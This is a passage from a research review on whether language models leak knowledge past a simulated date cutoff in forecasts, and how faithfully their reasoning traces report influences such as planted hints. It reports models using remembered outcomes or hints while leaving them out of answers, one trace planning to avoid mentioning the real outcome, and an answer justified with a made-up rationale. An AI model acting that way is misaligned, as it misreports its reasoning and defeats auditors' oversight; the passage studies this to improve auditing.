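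To find relevant features, they gave the models questions from the prediction market Kalshi, along with the date each market opened. They took it as a sign that a model was respecting the date if it picked the market's favourite at the time, and as a sign of hindsight if it picked the actual outcome when the market had favoured something else. They looked for features that were more active in one case than in the other. For Gemma 3 27B, they kept two features linked to awareness of the date and three linked to hindsight. For Qwen 3.5 27B, they tested the top 15.

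They tested the features on two other forecasting tasks with free-text answers. In one, the model named three firms that a given company might buy within a two-year period, which began about a year before a real acquisition became public. Naming the real target counted as leakage. In the other, the model predicted what would drive a drug company's growth, and any detail that became public only after the cutoff counted as leakage.

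Turning up date-awareness features reduced leakage on both tasks and in both models, while scores on general knowledge tests stayed roughly stable. Merchant and Levy call the reduction substantial but give its size only in charts. In Gemma, only one of the five features, labeled "by and before", had a useful effect. Suppressing the hindsight features made no difference. Hindsight could still have an internal basis, since the search may have found features that accompany hindsight without producing it, or the memory of an outcome may be spread over many features.

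Amplifying the same features did not reliably reduce leakage on the Kalshi questions. Merchant and Levy suspect that the market's favourite is a poor proxy for an honest forecast, and that fixed answer options leave less room for the method to work. The Kalshi questions resemble the forecasts in most backtests more than the free-text tasks do, so it remains unclear whether the method would help in backtests.

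Two of their examples also show that the trace and the leak can be only loosely connected. In the first, the prompt set the date to 1 January 2018 and asked which firms the mining company Newmont might buy. The unmodified model wrote in its trace that Newmont had acquired Goldcorp in 2019, and that this made Goldcorp the strongest candidate. Its answer recommended Goldcorp but cited only strategic fit, so someone who saw only the answer would have found no explicit violation.

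With the feature turned up, the model no longer named Goldcorp, so the answer counted as free of leakage. But the model mentioned in its trace that Newmont had bought another firm, Newcrest, in 2023, and it named Newcrest as one of its three picks.

The second example asked about Johnson & Johnson as of July 2019. In the passages that Merchant and Levy print, the unmodified model argued for the real target, Momenta, based on its drug research and mentioned no later event. The modified model left Momenta out but wrote that AstraZeneca had acquired another candidate in 2020. An auditor relying on these passages would have rejected the modified model's answer and accepted the unmodified model's, even though only the latter named the real target.

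### Concealment, rationalisation or influence on judgement

When an answer depends on the outcome but the trace never mentions it, the model may be concealing what it used, choosing its words so that a reader won't notice. It may also be rationalising with no aim to conceal. In that case, it recalls the outcome, settles on an answer and then writes an argument for it because it was prompted to give one. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* favours this second explanation. Or the memory may only influence the model's judgement, making some precedents come up more readily and some risks seem smaller, with no answer settled in advance.

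Under all three, the cutoff instruction itself makes the trace likely to omit later events. An instruction not to use later knowledge is, in effect, also an instruction not to mention it, so the omission is weak evidence that the model intended to hide the outcome.

Even a trace that seems to admit concealment can be ambiguous. In the modified Newmont example, the model wrote, "I must not sound like I'm using hindsight." This could be a plan to disguise the use of later knowledge. But the prompt had asked for a forecast from the standpoint of 2018, so it could also be a reminder to keep to that standpoint.

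To show concealment, researchers would need evidence that the text depends on who might read it. They could tell the model that nobody will check its reasoning and see whether it mentions events after the cutoff more often, although the model might not believe them. Stronger evidence would come from suppressing an internal feature linked to hiding information and finding that the model then stated the outcome it had used. None of the experiments described here did this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) suggests that a similar mismatch, between what models write in their reasoning and in their answers, is a by-product of training rather than intentional deception.

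Timing helps distinguish rationalisation from influence on judgement. If the model is rationalising, researchers should be able to read the remembered outcome from its internal activity before the trace begins, and the model should give the same answer when forced to respond immediately. If memory only influences its judgement, the forecast should move towards the outcome as the reasoning goes on.

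Replacing the trace with one that argues the other way is a less decisive test, because a model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it. On a task about anachronisms, Cox and colleagues could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet all five models changed more than half of their answers after reading a misleading argument.

Researchers could also copy a clean trace into an otherwise similar model whose training ended before the event. If that model gives the same number, the leak probably came through the choice of arguments. If its number is less accurate, the original model probably used its knowledge of the event in the last step. The comparison needs many questions and two models that draw similar conclusions from the same text, since a weaker model might give a different number for other reasons.

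Macar and colleagues favour the explanation that hints influenced the model's judgement in the traces they studied, which they call "nudged reasoning". One of their reasons is that hints usually fail to change a model's answer, which would be odd if the model simply adopted the hinted answer and argued for it. A model may adopt a remembered outcome more readily, because it has more reason to trust what it learned in training than a stranger's hint. Where nudged reasoning does occur, an auditor may find no false statement in the trace, because the bias lies in many small choices about what to recall and when to stop doubting.

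## How often do models leave out what influenced their answer?

Researchers can measure how often a model's reasoning trace leaves out an influence by planting one themselves, usually a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers in 25% to 99% of traces. Much of this variation comes from how researchers worded the hints and what they counted as an acknowledgement.

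### How the hint experiment works

The researcher first asks a model a question with no hint and records its answer. She then asks again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, she counts it as influenced and checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

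Most papers use "faithfulness rate" to mean how often a trace mentions a hint that influenced the answer. This measures only part of faithfulness, because a trace can mention a hint and still misdescribe its effect.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. On 100 of them, it picks the hinted option before seeing any hint, so those questions can't show an influence. On the other 900, after seeing the hint, it switches to the hinted option 200 times and to a different unhinted option 40 times. If 90 of the 200 traces for switches to the hinted option acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 90/200, or 45%.

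Some of those 200 switches may be chance, since models sometimes change their answer when anything in the prompt changes. The 40 switches that the hint can't explain give an estimate. Each question has two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so chance moved about 20 answers to each. If it moved another 20 to the hinted option, the hint itself caused only 180 switches. Assuming that none of the 20 chance traces acknowledge the hint, the corrected rate is 90/180, or 50%. With *m* acknowledgements, *k* switches to the hinted option, *o* switches to other options and *n* options per question, the formula is

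corrected rate = *m* / (*k* − *o*/(*n* − 2))

The correction assumes that a random switch is equally likely to land on any other option, although some wrong options are more tempting than others. The correction matters most for hints that rarely work. If only 40 answers in this example had switched to the hinted option, chance could explain half of them.

### Early tests

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which predates long-reasoning models, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted biasing cues in prompts. For example, they made the correct answers in the worked examples follow a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their explanations. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning*, Turpin and colleagues also found that models justified answers biased against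 certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model uses its trace at all. They cut traces short after each sentence in turn and had a 175-billion-parameter model answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. When they instead inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, the tasks ranked in almost the same order. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces.

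*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the measurement on other model families and found that it closely tracked accuracy. A model that already knows the answer will usually give it even when the trace is cut in half. Cutting a trace short therefore shows whether the model needed it, but doesn't show whether the trace left anything out.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in correct solutions to maths word problems and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B finish them. Sometimes a model mentioned the error before correcting it, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning it. All three models reached the right answer more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 also mentioned the larger errors more often, but in the other two models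 the additional correct answers came mainly from silent corrections. Making something easier for a model to detect doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to mention it.

### Hints in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried the hint experiment on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length did not show that it was complete.

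Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned the exploit.

Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, making 41,832 runs in total. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option.

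One hint only reordered the options so that its target came first. It rarely changed an answer, and Young left it out of the main comparison. The other five stated the target in words. Two systems judged the 10,276 influenced answers. The first, a pipeline, counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it matched any of a list of phrases such as "professor suggested", and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The second, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint.

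| Hint | Claim in the prompt | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by the pipeline | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
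| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed C | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

By Sonnet's judgement, the share of influential hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. A single model's rate could also vary widely between types of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that influenced it and 24.2% of the sycophancy hints.

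Young suggests that training for independent reasoning may discourage models from admitting that they deferred to a professor or an earlier answer, while safety training may encourage them to flag stolen answers. The experiment didn't test either idea.

Chance may explain part of the low rate for consistency hints, because Young did not correct for it. The reordering hint moved answers to its target in only 186 of 5,976 runs, and some of those changes were presumably due to the hint, so 186 is a rough upper limit on the number of switches due to chance. If chance produced 186 of the 650 switches after consistency hints, and none of those traces acknowledged the hint, Sonnet's rate would rise from 35.5% to 50%. The same correction would raise the rate for unethical hints only from 79.4% to 84%, so the gap between the two would shrink but remain large.

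### What counts as mentioning a hint

The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed most about the sycophancy hints involving the professor. The pipeline alone found an acknowledgement of the hint in 883 traces, and Sonnet alone found one in 2. Young (2026) reports in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that agreement on these hints was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06.

A typical disputed trace includes the professor's suggestion of B, followed by a statement that careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pipeline counts this as an acknowledgement because the professor is mentioned, but Sonnet doesn't because the analysis is given as the reason for the answer. The disagreement was reversed for metadata hints. In one trace, the reason given for choosing D was that it was "most consistent with the expected format". Sonnet classified this as a reference to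 the hint, but it matched nothing on the phrase list.

Young considers both standards defensible, and the better one depends on what the reader wants to know. If the model chose another option without the hint, a trace that credits only the chemistry probably misstates the reason for the answer, though the reader still learns of the professor's remark. An audit that searches traces for events after a cutoff, like the one in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tests whether the trace mentions something. Sonnet's stricter standard is closer to a test of faithfulness.

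The choice also changes which models look best:

| Model | Pipeline | Rank | Sonnet 4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 1 | 68.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 2 | 89.9% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 4 | 74.8% | 5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 9 | 81.0% | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 12 | 39.7% | 12 |

*Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two systems, but the first and fourth rows are hard to reconcile with that description. The correlation between the rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

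Young also reports a rate of 74.4% for the phrase list alone, but that figure is doubtful because the rates for the five hint types average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases. The panel of three models was given only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The median trace of OLMo-3-7B was 3,818 tokens long, so the panel would have missed a hint that came up only near the end. No people labelled the traces, so we don't know which system comes closer to a careful human reader.

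DeepSeek-R1 therefore has three published rates: 39% from Chen and colleagues, and 74.8% and 94.8% from Young. Besides the classifiers, Young points to more explicit hints and a possible update to the model as reasons the rates differ. *Lie to Me* cites the 39% as the overall rate, but *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* cites it as the rate for sycophancy hints alone.

### Traces and answers

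All these rates concern the trace, but many readers see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the traces and answers separately for keywords. The data come from the same runs, so this is a further analysis and not an independent replication. Of 10,506 answers that followed a hint, these shares contained a keyword:

| | Keyword in the answer | No keyword in the answer |
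|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the trace | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No keyword in the trace | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for someone reading the traces. The share of cases in which a keyword appeared only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The prompt asked for exactly one option, and many answers were just a single letter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which often answered this way, mentioned a hint in none of its 819 answers. A single-letter answer leaves out all the reasoning, so its failure to mention a hint is weak evidence of concealment.

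An answer that gives a false reason is more of a problem. In its trace for a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 found medical support for option B, but it followed the hint and chose D. Its answer then justified D with a physiological mechanism that appeared nowhere in the trace. An auditor who saw only the answer would have found a confident medical argument and no sign of the hint. Auditors are in much the same position with any model whose raw trace they can't get.

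The keyword search can err in both directions, so the true share of traces that never mention the hint could be higher or lower than 12%. It can count a trace as mentioning the hint when it doesn't, because some keywords also turn up in ordinary reasoning, such as "consistent" for consistency hints and "evaluation" for grader hints. It can also miss real mentions. For unethical hints, it looked for "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", so it would have missed a trace that mentioned the hint only as "the answer key says B".

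### Contradictory answers without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unreported influences without planting any. They gave 15 leading models, and one model without further training as a baseline, 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that reverse each other. For example, one pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

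The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answer to the first question is no and to the second is yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India lies in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. Each trace looks plausible when read alone, but the printed example for the second question no longer mentions the hemispheres and argues instead that "south" means little for places on different continents.

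To avoid counting ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one than on the other. The model's answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no, and that lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often.

| Model | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
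| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study reported a range of 3.2–19.6%, which better filtering of ambiguous questions brought down. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which is higher than the rates of the three best models in the table.

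Reversing a question might also just make a model recall different facts. In about half of the flagged pairs, the model made the same argument from different facts, such as two different release dates for a film. But in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, it used the same facts and changed only its argument, which recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly predict the lean from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. They describe their evidence for rationalisation as preliminary.

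Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest rate here, although it acknowledged only a quarter of the hints that influenced it in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The percentages have different denominators. A hint study counts omissions among the answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count flagged pairs among all pairs, including the many where nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The omission rate that Sonnet found in Young's data falls from 30% to about 10% when it is calculated over all runs with a written hint.

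### Why these rates don't carry over to cutoffs

Researchers can't remove a remembered outcome from a model the way they can remove a hint from a prompt, so they can't tell which forecasts the memory changed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found later events mentioned in fewer than 2% of traces, but that isn't the rate at which models acknowledge a memory that influenced them, because the denominator includes every forecast on the seen questions, whether or not memory affected it.

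Even if she could find those forecasts, she would have reasons to expect a different rate from the one in the hint experiments. A model can quote a hint from its prompt, but it has no such text to quote when it draws on a memory. The hint prompts also didn't forbid models to mention the hint, and Young's unethical hint included an instruction to use it, whereas a cutoff instruction discourages any mention of later events.

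The hints in these studies also pointed to wrong answers. A remembered outcome is usually right, which makes it more like a helpful hint, and models may acknowledge helpful hints far less often. Cornish and Rogers, whose study Young summarizes, gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The study tested only one model on one kind of puzzle.

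This suggests that models would report a remembered outcome less often than a planted hint, but the hint studies can't show how much less often.

Arcuschin and colleagues' method would miss leakage, even though it requires no hint to delete and looks for a bias that is already in the model. A model that can recall who won an election can answer yes when asked whether the winner will win and no when asked whether she will lose. Both answers are correct and consistent with each other, so the model would pass the test because of the knowledge it was told not to use.

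## Can checking the reasoning claim by claim find the leaks?

Checking a model's reasoning claim by claim can find leaks that the model states, including some that it falsely dates to before the cutoff. It can't find knowledge from after the cutoff that changes the forecast but is never stated. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) is probably the most thorough attempt so far. It splits the reasoning into factual claims, estimates when each one became public and how much it moved the forecast, and calculates the share of that movement that came from leaked claims.

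### Dating each claim

In their current version, the model has to list its evidence with a date for each fact, argue only from that list, and then give a forecast. For each claim *c*, the auditor looks for τ(*c*), the earliest date on which the public could have known it. The claim is leaked if that date is later than the simulated cutoff:

τ(*c*) > *t*₀

This date can be later than the period the claim describes. For example, the basketball player Kevin Durant's scoring average for the 2018–19 season is dated April 2019, when the season's statistics became final. If a claim gives only a year, such as 2023, the auditor uses the last day of that year.

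Some claims don't need a date check:

| Kind of claim | Example | Leaked? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and stable facts | The US Supreme Court has nine justices | Never |
| Events, measurements, publications and other dated facts | Apple's revenue for 2019 | If its date is after the cutoff |
| The outcome being forecast, and its consequences | The player signed for $164 million | Always |

In the experiments, 30% to 50% of claims belonged to the first or last group. For the other claims, a language model judges whether the date in the evidence list is plausible, and a web search follows only if the date is missing or seems wrong.

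One question was whether Elon Musk would be penalized for his tweet about taking Tesla private, with a cutoff of 1 September 2018. Of the model's seven claims, three were about a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which the model dated to late August. The date check changed the date to 29 September, after the cutoff. A fourth claim mentioned a $20 million fine, which revealed the outcome. A reader who trusted the model's own dates would have missed three of these four leaks.

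In the same example, the auditor put the other three claims in the category for timeless definitions, which gets no date check, although they described events from August 2018, including the tweet itself. The mislabeling did no harm here because the events came before the cutoff, but a later event with the same label would have passed unchecked.

The audit also covers only the evidence and argument the model presents. If a model recalls an outcome in its private reasoning and leaves it off the list, there is no claim to check.

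### Weighing each claim

A leaked claim may be a passing remark or the main reason for a forecast. Zhang and colleagues tell these apart using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. They treat each claim as a player and the forecast as the result.

The model is given different subsets of its claims and makes a new forecast from each one. A claim's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the forecast, averaged over every order in which the claims could be added.

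Suppose the reasoning contains two claims, A and B. The model's score is 0 with neither claim, 0.1 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.4 with both. If A comes first, A adds 0.1 and B adds 0.3. If B comes first, B adds 0.3 and A adds 0.1. The average contributions are therefore 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. If only B is leaked, then

leakage rate = 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 75%

Without weights, the rate would be 50%, because one of the two claims is leaked. In general, with φᵢ as the Shapley value of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ equal to 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 if not, the Shapley-weighted leakage rate is

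Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

The formula uses absolute values because a claim can also lower a forecast. When two claims make the same point, the formula splits the credit between them. If claim A alone, claim B alone and both together all gave a score of 0.4, each claim would get 0.2.

The number of subsets doubles with each added claim. Zhang and colleagues try every subset when there are at most eight claims, which takes up to 256 forecasts. For longer lists, they estimate the values from a sample of at most 1,200 subsets.

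### Results on 2,769 questions

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 2,769 questions. When the models had only an instruction to respect the cutoff, leaked claims made up 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% of the weight where leakage was possible, compared with 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2% where it was not.

A model can't leak an outcome it never learned, so the second set of figures must come from mistakes by the auditor or from facts that the model made up. These figures are low enough to suggest that most of the leakage in the first set is real. But they can't show how much unstated leakage the audit misses, because the model's answers to these questions contain no real leakage, stated or unstated.

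Invented facts can look like leaks. *TEMPO*, a later study by Zhang and Stadie, includes a forecast in which a model had to rank five energy companies by their returns in the six months after 1 December 2019. The model listed a closing price for each company on 29 May 2020, and the auditor marked all five prices as leaked. By those prices, all five companies had gained, Halliburton the most (8.4%) and Chevron the least (4.3%). Chevron actually did best of the five. The model had probably invented the prices, so they reflected little or no knowledge of what happened.

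### TimeSPEC

Zhang and colleagues also built a system, TimeSPEC, that tries to remove leaks before they reach the forecast. It works in five steps:

1. A model searches for documents from before the cutoff and drafts a forecast with a list of evidence.
2. A checker sorts and dates the claims, using web search for doubtful ones.
3. If any claim is leaked, the model writes a new draft without it.
4. The checker goes through the new draft in the same way.
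5. A model makes the final forecast from the approved claims.

The first version of the study tested TimeSPEC with Claude Sonnet 4 on 350 questions. The model had to predict who would win 98 US Supreme Court cases, estimate the salaries in 152 basketball contracts, and rank five companies by their share returns in each of the other 100 questions. The returns covered December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic moved the markets in ways nobody could have known about at the cutoff.

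On the court cases, leaked claims had less than 1% of the weight with every method. The other two tasks showed larger differences:

| Method | Salaries: leaked weight | Salaries: error | Shares: leaked weight | Shares: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff in the prompt | 24.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% | 0.543 |
| Cutoff instruction | 16.9% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0.523 |
| TimeSPEC | 6.0% | 37.9% | 0.1% | 0.167 |

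A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random rankings average 0. TimeSPEC's rankings were much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues argue that an honest forecaster should have done this badly, because the best predictor of these returns was a pandemic that hadn't started yet.

The current version repeats the three tasks with Qwen3.5-35B and adds two methods for comparison. In self-correction, the system checks claims without web search and has the model rewrite its forecast if it finds a leak. The other method adds search results to the prompt, filtered by date, but doesn't check the claims. The table gives the share of weight on leaked claims:

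| Method | Court cases | Salaries | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction | 11.7% | 58.5% | 26.0% |
| Self-correction | 5.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Date-filtered search | 32.5% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9% | 12.8% | 12.2% |

Search without checking made leakage worse on all three tasks because the filter let through later articles with unreliable dates. In one ranking of healthcare companies, all eight of the model's claims were leaked. Self-correction did slightly better than TimeSPEC throughout, even though it is simpler and doesn't look anything up.

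Leaks also tended to be among the most influential claims. In the salary forecasts with only a cutoff instruction, the most heavily weighted claim was a leak 70.8% of the time. It was often the real contract or a similar deal from the same period.

TimeSPEC removes every claim it identifies as leaked, so the 6% to 13% leakage that remained came from claims that its own checker accepted but the final audit rejected. *TEMPO* tested TimeSPEC with the same model on tests of the same type and size, and found that only 0.7% to 1.5% of claims were leaked. *TEMPO* didn't weight the claims, which may explain part of the difference, but it also used a different language model to judge the dates, and the result depends considerably on that choice.

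Durant's contract shows how hard it can be to date a claim. He agreed to join the Brooklyn Nets on 30 June 2019, a week after the cutoff, for about $41.1 million a year. The model dated a report of the agreement to "late June 2019". Self-correction accepted this date because, without a search, it couldn't distinguish the announcement from earlier rumors. TimeSPEC caught the leak and forecast $29.5 million instead of $41.0 million.

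Zhang and colleagues call that an honest error because $29.5 million was roughly the league's maximum salary for a player with Durant's experience. But elsewhere in the case study they put that maximum at about $39.9 million. If the higher figure is right, a forecaster using only information from before the cutoff could have come close to the real salary, and keeping to the cutoff doesn't fully explain TimeSPEC's large error. Lower accuracy after a correction doesn't by itself show that a forecast has stopped relying on leaked information.

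### Knowledge that gets no weight

Shapley values divide up the change in the forecast between having no claims and having all of them:

Σ φᵢ = forecast with all claims − forecast with no claims

The starting point is the forecast made with no claims, so anything that already affects that forecast gets no weight. That includes remembered outcomes, because the same model that may have learned the outcome also makes these forecasts. The prompts for the subsets also don't mention the cutoff.

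In the invented merger of Halden Foods, suppose the model has memorized that the deal went through and puts the probability of that outcome at 0.90 before it sees any claims. Two precedents from before the cutoff then add 0.02 each, raising the forecast to 0.94. Neither precedent is leaked, so the leakage rate is 0%. A copy of the model that hadn't memorized the outcome might have started at 0.50. In that case, the memorized outcome raised the forecast by 0.40, ten times as much as the two precedents together, but the leakage rate doesn't include it.

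A high rate can be misleading too. If a single leaked claim moved the forecast from 0.90 to 0.91, the rate would be 100%, even though the claim barely changed the forecast. Memory can also give a permitted claim too much weight. A claim that the Nets were interested in Durant might trigger recall of the contract he signed, and the effect of that memory would then be attributed to the permitted claim.

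In one of the published cases, the model's starting forecast, made without any claims, may have come from memory. In *Hargress v. SSA*, a dispute over disability benefits, the model was certain that the government would win, which it did. All five of its claims were leaked, so the rate was 100%. Each had exactly a fifth of the weight, even though one gave only a date for the decision and not the winner. If the model already remembered the result, none of the claims would have changed its forecast, and the program may have divided the weight equally because it had no effect to measure. This is only a guess, because the case study doesn't include the forecast with no claims.

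Across a set of forecasts, one can compare how much stated leakage a correction removes with how much accuracy falls. In the test on 2,769 questions, self-correction reduced Qwen3.5's leakage rate from 5.2% to 1.6%, while its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.9%. The model may have mentioned the leaked knowledge without needing it for its answers, or it may have kept using that knowledge without stating it.

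Another possibility is that the leaks helped and the correction worked. Suppose the 3.6 points of leakage that disappeared came from 3.6% of the questions, and the model got all of these right with the help of leaks. Without the leaks, it would have got about 80% of them right, so its overall accuracy would have fallen by about 0.7 points, close to the actual drop of 0.6. Because there was so little stated leakage to begin with, we can't use accuracy to tell these explanations apart.

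The share rankings in the first version are more informative because there was little a forecaster could legitimately know. Adding a cutoff instruction reduced the leaked weight from 17.1% to 3.4%, but the rank correlation fell only from 0.543 to 0.523. If the stated leaks had been the main source of the model's success, its rankings should have become much worse. More likely, the model stopped mentioning the pandemic in most of its forecasts but still ranked the companies as if it knew about the pandemic. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they audited whole traces.

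*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that a trace without explicit future facts doesn't rule out leakage from the model's memory.

### Can the last step exclude memory?

TimeSPEC guards against unstated knowledge mainly through its last step. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the final model may use only the question and the approved claims, and that this guarantees a forecast based entirely on verified information.

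However, a language model also performs the final step, and the restriction is an instruction in its prompt to use "ONLY this evidence" and add no new facts. The prompt still names the people or companies involved, so if the model learned in training what Durant signed for, it can use that figure. This restriction is much like a simulated cutoff, with a list of permitted facts instead of a date. A later check can remove a forbidden fact from the evidence, but no similar check catches a number that is more accurate than the evidence supports.

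The researchers acknowledge part of this in their first version, where they concede that leaked information stays in the model's memory and that TimeSPEC only blocks it. *TEMPO* lists that memory among the sources TimeSPEC can use when it makes a forecast. In the current version, the final step runs when the system has detected a leak, so a draft that uses later knowledge without stating it would pass the check and keep its forecast.

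Still, the last step probably does limit the model's use of memory somewhat. On the share rankings, TimeSPEC's correlation was 0.167, compared with 0.523 for the cutoff instruction alone, so the model can't have been using its knowledge of the pandemic as freely. Some of the drop may also have come from having less evidence to work with.

*TEMPO* provides a rough baseline from questions about early 2026, which neither of its two models could have seen in training. It converts rank correlations to a scale from 0 to 1, where random rankings average 0.5:

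| Model | TimeSPEC, shares in 2019–20 | Cutoff instruction, shares in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.517 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.590 | 0.497 |

Qwen3-30B did little better than chance with TimeSPEC, as one would expect if the system kept out most of the model's knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B did noticeably better. *TEMPO* generally interprets scores above the baseline as genuine forecasting, but remembered facts left out of the reasoning would raise them too. The comparison is also uneven because TimeSPEC had search results and the baseline didn't, and the 2026 market may have been harder to predict.

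A single forecast with no detected leakage leaves the same doubt. One task was to rank five healthcare companies as of 1 December 2019. Moderna, which later developed a COVID-19 vaccine, had the highest return. TimeSPEC put Moderna first, citing the company's strong recovery in 2019, and its answer had a leakage rate of 0%. An analyst could have made that argument at the time, but a model drawing on later information about the vaccine could have produced it too. A random guess would have picked the right company one time in five.

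### Outcomes that a model recalls and then disowns

Sometimes, in its reasoning trace, a model states a fact from after the cutoff, then adds that it isn't allowed to use that fact. Whether this is a violation depends on the rule the auditor applies.

Merchant and Levy use a strict rule. While looking for internal features linked to dates, they had a language model label reasoning segments of about 256 tokens. A segment counts as using hindsight if it states something that happened after the permitted date, even if it immediately says that the knowledge is off limits, because "the knowledge is already on the page". A general remark such as "I must not use hindsight" gets a different label and isn't a violation, since it reveals no later fact.

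In one of their examples, the task is to predict, as of 9 April 2024, whether Tesla would present its robotaxi before 9 August. The trace starts with legitimate reasons for doubt, such as Elon Musk's record of delays. It then includes the fact that the event took place in October, and ends with the conclusion that "not before August 9" is correct. Under Merchant and Levy's rule, this is both honest forecasting and hindsight. A Shapley audit would measure how much the October date added, and might give it little weight if the other reasons already led to the same answer.

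*ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents judge where AI research is heading, defines leakage more narrowly. Its auditors report "hard leakage" only when an output meets five conditions. The rule covers identifiable things from after the cutoff that the output presents as already existing at the cutoff. An output that names a later system and says it came later wouldn't count. The benchmark doesn't measure what the models learned about later research in training.

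The strict rule has an advantage for forecasts, because a fact can still affect a forecast after the model has called it off limits. Merchant and Levy print a trace in which a model had to predict, as of January 2021, which firms Microsoft might buy. The trace included a plan to "avoid mentioning the actual outcome" (Microsoft's bid for Activision Blizzard), and the model then named Activision as its first choice. Its answer gave only business reasons, and the trace can't show whether those reasons alone would have led to that choice.

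In another run, with a date-awareness feature turned up, the model wrote in its reasoning that Microsoft had tried and failed to buy Discord in 2021. It then wrote that it couldn't know about the failure, so it was free to predict Discord as a target, and it made Discord its first pick. It set aside the failure but still used the bid itself, which was also off limits.

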